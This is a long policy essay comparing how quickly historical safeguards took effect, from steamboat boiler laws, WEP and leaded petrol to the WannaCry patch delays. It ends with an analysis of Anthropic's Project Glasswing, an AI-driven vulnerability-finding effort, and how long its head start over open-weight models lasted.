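The lawmakers who passed Britain's Locomotive Act in 1865 could have set its speed limit by vehicle weight, as their successors did in 1896, or given the Act an expiry date, even though they could not have foreseen the petrol engine. Repeal was legally simple but took 31 years because the railways and the carriage trade gained from the Act from the start, while the people who would have gained most from its repeal had no industry yet.

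California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, models of the same size would have cost less than $100 million to train, so the law would have stopped covering them even though they were just as dangerous. The red flag law also became outdated, but in its case by covering vehicles that were much safer than the ones it was written for.

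### WEP and wireless networks

Anyone nearby can pick up a wireless network's signals, so the engineers who wrote the first Wi-Fi standard included encryption in it. That was in 1997, before most people had heard of Wi-Fi. The encryption, called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), came early but was badly designed.

WEP encrypted each packet of data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits generated from a secret key. This is safe only if no stream is used twice. Otherwise, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted packets to cancel out the stream, and then often work out what both contain. To vary the stream, WEP attached a number to each packet, but there were only about 16.8 million possible numbers. A busy network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits a second would use them all in about five hours. If a device picked the numbers at random, there was an even chance of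 a repeat after about 4,800 packets, or five seconds at that rate.

Cryptographers already knew the danger of reusing a stream. American codebreakers had read Soviet messages in the 1940s because the Soviets had used some pages of their secret keys twice. But the committee that wrote the standard got too little review from outside cryptographers. It also had to keep the chips cheap and satisfy American export rules, which favoured short keys. In 2001 researchers published a worse flaw that revealed the key, and by 2007 an attacker could recover the key in under a minute.

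By then many businesses depended on WEP. In 2005 thieves broke into the American retailer TJX's network through a shop's WEP-protected Wi-Fi, and went on to steal the details of at least 45 million payment cards. Without WEP the shop might have had no encryption, or its managers might have realised that the network was open and kept card details off it.

Engineers repaired part of the damage. In 2003 the industry released a stopgap that ran on most existing devices after a software update. A properly secure standard followed in 2004, but it usually needed new chips. The payment card industry let shops keep using WEP until mid-2010, thirteen years after its introduction. NIST held an open competition for quantum-proof algorithms partly to avoid this kind of mistake.

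### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Warning before the safeguard | Who had to act | Substitute | Changing the safeguard later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 3 years | A few laboratories | Weakened bacteria, after more than a year | Easy, because NIH could revise its own rules |
| Ozone layer | 13 years | A few companies and many governments | Less harmful gases, within a few years | Easy to tighten by vote |
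| Year 2000 bug | Nearly 30 years, mostly unused | Every organisation with old software | Repaired or new software | Seldom necessary |
| Red flag law | A few years of accidents | Parliament and vehicle owners | Lighter vehicles, two decades later | A new Act, after 31 years |
| WEP | Decades, but the designers missed it | One committee, then every device maker and owner | A stopgap after 6 years, a secure standard after 7 | Slow, because owners had to update or replace devices |

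Warning time explains little about whether these safeguards came in time. The biologists had the shortest useful warning and acted within three years, while the designers of WEP overlooked a weakness that specialists had known about for half a century. Early knowledge helped only when it reached the people making the decision. A telephone call from a colleague was enough in Berg's case because the experiment that had to change was his own.

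The number of actors matters most when those who pay for a safeguard are not the ones it protects. Millions of organisations repaired their software before 2000 without a treaty, because a bank that skipped the work would have lost its own records. A CFC maker that stopped production alone would have lost sales to its competitors and saved very little ozone. In *The success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, Young attributes part of the treaty's success to the limited number of chemicals, uses and companies involved, and contrasts this with fossil fuels, which nearly everyone uses.

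The situation with the most capable AI models is closer to that of CFCs. A few companies train them, and each would lose by slowing down, while most of the benefit would go to others. Open-weight models make coordination harder, because anyone who has downloaded one can remove its safeguards, and an agreement among the companies would not bind those users.

Substitutes weaken the opposition to a safeguard. Once DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, a ban that applied to all its competitors was no longer a pure loss. AI companies would be in a similar position if they had a safer kind of model that did the same work at a similar price. Without one, a strict rule would require them to give up something their customers want. Biologists also gave something up when they agreed to the moratorium, but only for seven months and at a time when they had no customers.

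Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable applies to safeguards too. NIH could loosen rules that proved too strict, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits that proved too weak. In both cases, the people who received new evidence could also act on it. By contrast, the cryptographers who published the flaws in WEP in 2001 could not update a shop's Wi-Fi equipment.

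## Historical safeguards that came late

Late safeguards are easier to judge than early ones because people can compare the harm before and after. This comparison can mislead because technologies often become safer without any law, so a safeguard should be judged by how much faster the harm fell than it would have otherwise.

### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level then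 fell, and the metal above it overheated and weakened.

In 1817, a committee in Philadelphia proposed preventing boiler explosions by testing boilers, as gunmakers tested barrels, and adding a second safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. The state legislature ignored it. In 1830 the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry, and in 1836 they recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

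Congress passed its first steamboat law in 1838. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but did not tell inspectors what to look for. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was the $5 they got from the owner for each inspection. Most just looked at the boiler, which reveals little about the pressure it can hold. The Act also made owners liable for explosions, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

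One of its rules may even have caused explosions. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which let steam escape while the pumps were idle and lowered the water in the boiler further. Critics complained about this within a year.

The second Act, in 1852, required a yearly pass-or-fail test of each boiler. An inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped the pressure up to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaked instead of exploding. The Act also required a locked safety valve, a reliable water supply and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors now received a salary and could refuse a licence to an incompetent engineer or pilot. The president appointed nine supervisors to oversee them, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

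*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates yearly explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The table shows totals of those estimates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 3.0 billion | 246 |
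| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 billion | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 billion | 28 |

The death rate on steamboats fell by more than 60 per cent after 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no evidence that the first Act contributed. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders improved their gauges and replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. Shortly before 1852, many boats also gained a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", which kept supplying water to the boilers while the boat was docked. The Franklin Institute's findings spread slowly. It had printed only 500 separate copies, and few crews knew of the findings until the Patent Office published long extracts in 10,000 copies in 1849.

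The second Act did reduce boiler explosions. Langlois and colleagues used the trend before 1852 to estimate how often boilers would have exploded without the Act. Applying their rates to the traffic of the following eight years gives about 131 explosions, compared with the 47 that happened. At about twelve deaths per explosion, the Act saved roughly 1,000 lives in that time.

If such a law had cut explosions by the same proportion from 1839, it would have saved about another 1,000 people on these rivers in the fourteen years between the two Acts. Both estimates assume that the old trend would have continued, and the new pumps may have caused some of the reduction. The benefit also shrank as boats became safer anyway. Explosions were 77 per cent below the expected rate in 1853, but only 42 per cent below it in 1860.

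The 1852 Act worked quickly because it applied to boats already in service. It took effect in January 1853, though Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reports that Congress let inspectors excuse some owners for another ninety days. Luck also helped in 1853, when explosions killed 10 people on the western rivers, compared with 114 in 1854.

The yearly pressure test probably did more good than the automatic alarm that the Treasury had installed on hundreds of boats. The alarm relied on an alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot. It apparently worked badly, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers resisted it until it disappeared in the early 1860s.

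The figures also end just before the worst accident, the explosion of the steamboat Sultana near Memphis in April 1865. The boat had a badly patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,000 people, though it had permission to carry fewer than 400. More than 1,700 people died, about three times as many as in all the explosions from 1853 to 1860. The Act already prohibited such a boiler, but officials did not enforce the ban. In 1871 Congress put all steamboat inspection under one national service with power to limit passenger numbers.

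### Early rules and late inspections in Europe

France regulated boilers much earlier than Britain. In 1823, when France had about 200 steam engines and none had yet caused an accident there, the government required safety valves and plugs that melted if the boiler overheated. Five years later it set a formula for the thickness of the metal. Britain had considered rules for steamboats in 1817, but by then the country had thousands of boilers. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that applying a standard to all of them seemed impractical, while exempting the old ones would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one. Britain had no such regulations for factory boilers until 1902.

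In the 1860s, France and Britain both had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, although one would expect France to have been much safer. British boilers covered by specialist insurers had only about two. These insurers, the first of which opened in 1859, inspected each boiler five times a year, including once from the inside, while French officials came once a year and checked only the outside. One British company charged 17 shillings a year for inspections and 3 shillings for insurance, so its customers were mainly paying for prevention.

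Owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the difference. But explosions in Britain as a whole became rarer in the 1870s as inspections spread. Between 1882 and 1892, Britain and France had almost the same rate of explosions, but Britain had about half as many deaths per boiler. The United States, where inspection of factory boilers remained patchy, had about four times as many explosions per boiler as either country.

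The French boiler rules focused on how boilers were made, but most explosions came from wear and poor maintenance. Regular inspections can deal with wear even if they start late. Early regulation was worth more for gasworks, where much of the danger came from the design. French rules from the 1820s required fireproof materials and rods to steady the tanks. In London, some companies stored gas in huge sacks or old beer barrels, and the city had no board to oversee its gasworks until 1872.

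Lock-in can begin with a single expensive installation. France wrote its rules for gas after someone had built the world's largest gas tank in central Paris. Removing the tank would have meant paying its owner heavy compensation, so the government wrote rules that let it stay. Those rules also made it easier to build such tanks in other cities.

### Cars and the slow replacement of the fleet

Americans owned about 8 million cars in 1920 and 23 million in 1930. By the end of 1951, about a million Americans had died on the roads. Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars until 1966, and the main standards took effect in 1968.

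Driving had become much safer in the meantime. Langlois and colleagues quote rates of 18.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 5.5 in 1967. But the rate fell by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967. Over the next ten years it fell by 39 per cent. The standards were one reason, along with a lower national speed limit from 1974 and better emergency care.

A standard for new cars takes a long time to protect most people. Suppose drivers replace one fifteenth of all cars each year, always scrapping the oldest. After five years a new rule covers a third of the cars on the road, and after fifteen years it covers all of them. If cars are instead scrapped at random, because accidents destroy new cars as well as old ones, the rule covers 29 per cent after five years and 64 per cent after fifteen. Real fleets fall between these two cases.

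This makes it easy to underestimate the harm from delay. Suppose a safety feature would prevent 1,500 deaths a year if every car had it, and one fifteenth of the fleet is replaced each year, oldest cars first. If a rule requiring the feature in new cars is delayed by a year, an extra fifteenth of the fleet lacks it in each of the next fifteen years. The delay therefore leads to 100 more deaths a year, or 1,500 in total, even though the rule would have prevented only about 100 in its first year.

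Most new car safety features start out on a few expensive models. In 2012 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American car insurers fund, estimated that a new feature typically takes about three decades to reach 95 per cent of cars on the road. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in 1995 and became compulsory on new American cars in the 2012 model year. If every car were replaced after fifteen years, all American cars would have it by around 2027.

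Seat belts faced a second delay because people had to wear them. New cars had to have belts from 1968, but in 1984 about 14 per cent of Americans in front seats wore them. If half of all cars have belts and 14 per cent of the people in those cars wear them, 7 per cent of travellers are protected.

New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and by 1990 about half of Americans wore them. Such laws could work within a few years because most cars on the road already had belts. If the government had waited until people were willing to wear belts before requiring carmakers to install them, replacing the older cars would have added about fifteen years. When a safeguard needs both equipment and a change of habit, it therefore makes sense to start with the equipment.

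NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. About 40,000 of these were in 2019 alone, more than twice the yearly average, because by then nearly every car had the older features. NHTSA values the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. Seat belts have saved the most people, accounting for 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved by 2012 in an earlier NHTSA estimate, which Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* breaks down by feature.

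These numbers probably overstate what the law achieved. According to the Federal Register (2015), NHTSA's model starts from actual deaths and estimates how many more people would have died in cars with none of the safety features. The earlier estimate includes features that manufacturers installed before any rule required them. Carmakers would also have added some of the other features without the law, though probably later and on fewer models. Even a tenth of the official total would be 86,000 lives, and the law came more than forty years after cars became common.

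### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. In 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. A government committee studied garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and called for further research. For decades, the lead industry paid for most of that research.

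American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973. New cars from the 1975 model year needed unleaded fuel for another reason, since lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. Carmakers therefore wanted leaded petrol gone, and demand for it fell as drivers replaced their old cars. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021.

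Americans' exposure to lead fell almost as soon as the amount in petrol did. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in petrol roughly halved, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37 per cent. By around 1990, the average blood level was 78 per cent lower than in the late 1970s. Once exposure stops, half of the lead in a person's blood is gone within about a month.

Lead stays in bones for decades, however, and in the soil beside busy roads for even longer. Damage to a child's brain is largely permanent, and a later ban could not reverse it. The researchers McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. They calculated this from blood lead levels rather than IQ tests, so the total is uncertain.

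Safeguards against asbestos came even more slowly. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was harming workers' lungs. Britain introduced dust controls for some asbestos factories in 1931, banned the two most dangerous types in 1985 and banned the last type in 1999. In the late 2010s about 2,500 people a year were still dying in Britain of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually more than thirty years after they breathed in the fibres. Many buildings from before 2000 still contain asbestos, where builders and electricians can disturb it.

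The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies the European Environment Agency published in 2001, cites a Dutch estimate of the harm caused by delaying a ban on asbestos. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and its health ministry expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of them but come too late for the other 18,600. On average, each month of delay between 1965 and 1993 added about 100 victims.

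Cases chosen because governments acted too late cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. The second volume therefore includes a review of 88 supposed false alarms, most of them cited by critics of regulation. The reviewers judged only four to be cases of unnecessary regulation. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness.

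The review shows that many well-known examples of overreaction are weak, but it doesn't show that only one warning in twenty is false. The reviewers excluded alarms that had never led to regulation and cases where scientists still disagreed about the danger. Cheap precautions that turned out to be pointless probably never appeared on the critics' lists.

### Early electricity

Electric wiring falls between the early and late cases, because people wrote the safety rules while the technology was spreading. Power companies began lighting American streets and offices around 1880, and badly installed wires soon started fires. New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881, and a society of British engineers published its own the following year. In 1897 American insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a national code. By 1907 only about 8 per cent of American homes had electricity,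 so most homes got their wiring after the code existed.

Insurers had good reasons to act early. They paid for the fires, so they knew which installations caused them, and they could offer a lower premium to owners who followed the rules. A laboratory they funded tested switches, sockets and wires, and in 1898 it published a list of approved products, so builders could choose safe parts without understanding electricity. The code could also be revised as more was learnt, and it is still revised every three years.

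Overhead wires were harder to fix. By the late 1880s New York's streets were full of them, and several companies fought in court against orders to bury them. In October 1889 a current killed a repairman, John Feeks, in front of a lunchtime crowd. The city then cut down many of the wires, and parts of New York went back to gas lamps for months. Burying the wires from the start would have avoided much of this disruption, but the first companies would have had to pay more before they knew whether people wanted electric light.

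### When a late start still helps

A late safeguard prevents the most harm when the harm recurs every year. Suppose a machine would kill 100 people a year for fifty years, and the government acts after twenty. If its rule covers every machine at once, as the boiler tests did, it prevents 3,000 of the 5,000 deaths. If it covers only new machines, and replacing the old ones takes fifteen years, it prevents 2,250. Fewer people die during the replacement period when products are short-lived. The average western steamboat was about three and a half years old, so even a rule covering only new boats would have spread through the fleet quickly. Software can change even faster because its maker can update products already in use.

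Substances like asbestos kill people long after exposure. Suppose each year of use causes 100 deaths thirty years later. A ban after twenty years would come ten years before the first death, but 2,000 people would still die. If the government waited for the first death, thirty years of use would already have made 3,000 deaths unavoidable. The longer people take to fall ill, the more harm is already unavoidable when the first clear evidence appears. CFCs posed a similar problem because they stay in the air long after factories stop making them.

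Criminals who use AI to clone voices for fraud need new victims every month, so a late safeguard can still protect everyone they have not yet cheated. But if a company publishes the parameters of a dangerous model, no later rule can delete all the copies. A government with limited time should usually deal first with harms that cannot be reversed, even if recurring harms are doing more damage at the moment.

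Substitutes matter as much for late safeguards as for early ones. Refiners could make good petrol without lead, and builders could insulate with glass fibre instead of asbestos, so neither ban forced people to give up driving or warm houses. Steamboat owners did not need a substitute because they could repair a boiler that failed its test and keep using it. Late rules are much harder to introduce when the only remedy is to stop using something that millions of people rely on.

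### Do disasters speed up action?

Congress passed each of the first two steamboat Acts after a disaster, but in several other years it did nothing after one. The table lists six well-known accidents.

| Accident | Deaths | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna, 1824 | 13 | Discussed a ban on high-pressure engines but passed nothing |
| Helen McGregor, 1830 | About 60 | Ordered an inquiry, and a bill failed in 1832 |
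| Moselle, April 1838 | About 150 | Passed the first Act after 73 days |
| Louisiana, November 1849 | About 150 | Passed nothing for almost three years |
| Henry Clay, July 1852 | At least 70 | Passed the second Act after 33 days |
| Sultana, April 1865 | More than 1,700 | Passed the third Act after almost six years |

Congress acted within weeks when lawmakers had already done most of the work, and the number of deaths explains little about how fast it moved. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, three months before the Moselle exploded, and only the House was holding it up. The 1852 Act specified details as small as the spacing of pipes inside the boiler, which nobody is likely to have worked out in 33 days. Parts of it had been under discussion for years. For example, *A Bill To amend an act*, introduced in the House in 1844, would have set qualifications for steamboat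 engineers.

The Henry Clay, which burned on the Hudson, was also only one of many steamboat accidents in 1852. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. This is hard to reconcile with the 238 deaths that Langlois and colleagues count on the western rivers in all of that year, but by either count 1852 was a bad year. A disaster may therefore be more likely to help settle an existing debate than to start a new one.

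The law Congress passed depended on the draft it had ready. In 1838 it also had the Franklin Institute's recommendations, but it left out the minimum standards, and the weak law stood for fourteen years. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) identifies the same flaw in the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, because the bill left important details for a state agency to decide later. The comparison is only partly fair, because the 1838 Act left the details to hundreds of separate inspections rather than to one agency. Giving a single expert agency the power to write rules was one of the strengths of the 1871 Act.

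Other people also have proposals ready when a disaster happens. Thomas Edison used the deaths from New York's overhead wires to call for a ban on alternating current, the system his competitors sold. Burying the wires would have dealt with the danger from both his system and theirs, but Edison argued against it. He failed to get the ban, partly because engineers who did not work for him could explain what was wrong with it.

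Some dangers never produce a disaster that people notice. Car crashes killed about 50,000 Americans in 1966, but mostly one or two at a time. A scandal, rather than any single crash, prompted Congress to act that year. The lawyer Ralph Nader had published a book about unsafe cars, and General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate him.

A disaster can also draw attention to the wrong part of a danger. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive for leaded petrol. Several cities banned the fuel, and its manufacturer stopped selling it the following May. Sales resumed in 1926 after the companies made their factories safer, which protected the workers but did not reduce the lead coming out of exhaust pipes.

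## Security fixes for software already in use

A software company, unlike a maker of boilers or cars, can write one fix and send it to all its customers overnight. Software updates should therefore be the safeguard that loses the least value from a late start.

Copying the fix is only a small part of the work, though. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the maintainer, the company or group of volunteers responsible for the program. The maintainer then writes a fix, or patch, and users install it. If confirming a flaw takes 20 days, telling the maintainer 5, writing the fix 14 and installing it 60, users are protected 99 days after someone finds the flaw. Writing the fix twice as fast would save only 7 of those days.

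### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry began locking people's files and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix for that flaw on 14 March, 59 days earlier.

Most victims of the 2017 WannaCry attack had not installed the available fix. In England, the health service's IT body told hospitals to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

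The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 per cent of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. Many people had blamed computers running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Hospitals had some reason to hesitate to install the fix, because an update can stop a scanner from working, and the scanner's supplier may control its software.

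The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the agency's hacking tools. A warning a year earlier would have given organisations that were slow to update another year to install the fix, but it would not have protected computers that nobody ever updates.

Not everyone installed the fix, even after WannaCry. On 27 June, 105 days after the fix was released, a program called NotPetya used the same flaw and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so the fix alone would not have stopped it.

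### Attacks that begin before the fix

WannaCry's victims had two months to protect themselves, but attackers now often leave no time. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, calculates the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, that average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Mandiant estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came an average of a week before the fix.

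The average time from fix to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it. The average is −7 days, but anyone who installs each fix within four days is safe from nine of the ten attacks. A few more very early attacks can also push the average below zero, even if the others come no sooner than they used to.

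The figure also covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and counts only the first attack on each. In 2025 at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fix came out in late July, and three more groups attacked it afterwards. Organisations that installed the fix at once were too late to block the earlier attacks but in time to block the later ones.

Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, considers it routine for attackers to exploit software flaws before they are fixed. In *M-Trends 2026*, he reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 32 per cent of the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, so even perfect patching would not have prevented most of them. He attributes the vast majority of that year's successful break-ins to human and organisational failures rather than directly to AI.

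When attackers use a flaw before a fix exists, faster installation cannot prevent the first attacks. Defenders have to find the flaw sooner.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic set out to help defenders do this for much of the world's important software at once. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help. Anthropic withheld it from general release but gave defenders access through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Deployment here means the point when anyone, including attackers, can use a comparable model.

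The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises them up to $100 million worth of use of the model. Anthropic will also donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many companies depend on this software, although volunteers maintain much of it.

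By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed those fixes. The maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

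In November the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws then had 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September the total had grown by more than 200 findings a day, while the number marked as fixed had grown by about two a week.

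### Where the fixes got stuck

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 fixes on the dashboard. The dashboard includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. The table uses the dashboard's figures for November. The table's two columns cover different sets of flaws, so only their proportions are comparable.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws only | 2 November, all flaws |
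|---|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Reports to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixes | 75 | 629 |

By November, outside experts had checked only 17 per cent of the findings, so most were delayed before they reached a maintainer. Anthropic acknowledged in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, close to the one in seven in May. Checking and fixing were therefore both bottlenecks, and more checking alone would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

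Much faster discovery produced few extra fixes because volunteers could fix only so many flaws a month. Suppose a project's volunteers can fix 10 flaws a month but usually learn of only 5. If an AI model finds 50 a month, ten times as many, the volunteers fix 10, twice as many as before, and the other 40 join the queue. Most of the money Anthropic promised also went to finding flaws rather than to the volunteers, although partners could use the model to help write fixes too.

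As with the year 2000 bug, a long queue matters less if people deal with the worst problems first. That requires reliable ratings, but Cornelißen cites an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put the share at 51.3 per cent. Volunteers with time for only a few repairs must therefore first work out which flaws are the most serious.

In October Anthropic began offering a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. Leaving the checking to maintainers saves Anthropic's experts time but takes up some of the maintainers' own. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no security flaw, 6 described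 minor flaws and 9 were still undecided.

Curl is unusually well tested, so reports about it may be worse than average. Outside experts judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked to be valid. But that figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so it overstates how useful the average report is to them.

Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for software flaws and has reported 120 to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80 per cent. The projects received an average of 8 reports each, compared with about 7.5 for Anthropic, so the number of reports per project does not alone explain why Anthropic's fix rate is so much lower. Cornelißen attributes the high fix rate to checking reports carefully and including proof of each flaw that maintainers can reproduce. The sample is tiny, and the projects may have had more time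 or easier flaws to fix, but the result is still a reason to doubt that volunteers ignore good reports.

Flaws were fixed much faster when whoever found them owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than all the fixes marked on the public ledger, which excludes partners' fixes to their own products. In another Anthropic programme, companies used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. A company that scans its own code doesn't have to persuade an outside maintainer, and it employs the people who write the fixes.

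VulnCheck's numbers are therefore good evidence that Glasswing has fixed little open-source software, but poor evidence about the project as a whole. The partners' work could be worth much more, though outsiders can't verify this. Anthropic reported how many serious flaws its partners found, but not the total they fixed. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

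VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number could also mean that the project had succeeded in its aim of fixing flaws before anyone attacked them. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need to know how often attackers use similar flaws found by others.

The number of findings marked as duplicates also rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Some of that increase may be late bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates its ledger in large batches. VulnCheck had warned that others would find flaws left waiting, and if defenders can find them independently, attackers can too. But if somebody else has already fixed a duplicate, users are just as safe, even though the ledger does not count that as a fix.

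### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai delayed the release of its parameters by two weeks, to around 28 August, about 143 days after Glasswing's launch. In September, the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that similarly capable models "have now arrived". By its account the head start had ended permanently, because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is released.

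Epoch AI's figures suggest a somewhat longer gap. Barry (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have arrived between early October and early November. An index of many tests can give a different answer from a comparison of one ability, and Fasano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could build a complete attack by itself.

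Other estimates are similar or slightly shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable in cybersecurity as a Claude model from February. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

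Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the capabilities were already out of anyone's control. That claim was probably about two months too early. The best open-weight model in June had reached the level of February's closed models, but AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability in April, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody could be sure in June how soon open-weight models would match those two. Anyone planning Glasswing in April could reasonably have expected a lead time of four to ten months.

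With the stage times from the start of this section and a head start of 143 days, fixes reach users in time only for flaws found in the first 44 days. If users install fixes within a week instead of 60 days, the whole process takes 46 days, and flaws found in the first 97 days can be fixed in time. Faster installation would therefore more than double the time available to find flaws, without any improvement in the model used to find them.

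Few of the open-source findings were fixed by that deadline. On 8 September, eleven days after the likely release of GLM-5.3's parameters, the ledger listed 26,153 findings, with 202 marked as fixed. The rest were still worth fixing after 28 August, since attackers still had to find each flaw and decide to use it. But the value of those fixes falls with delay, and it fell faster once attackers had a better tool.

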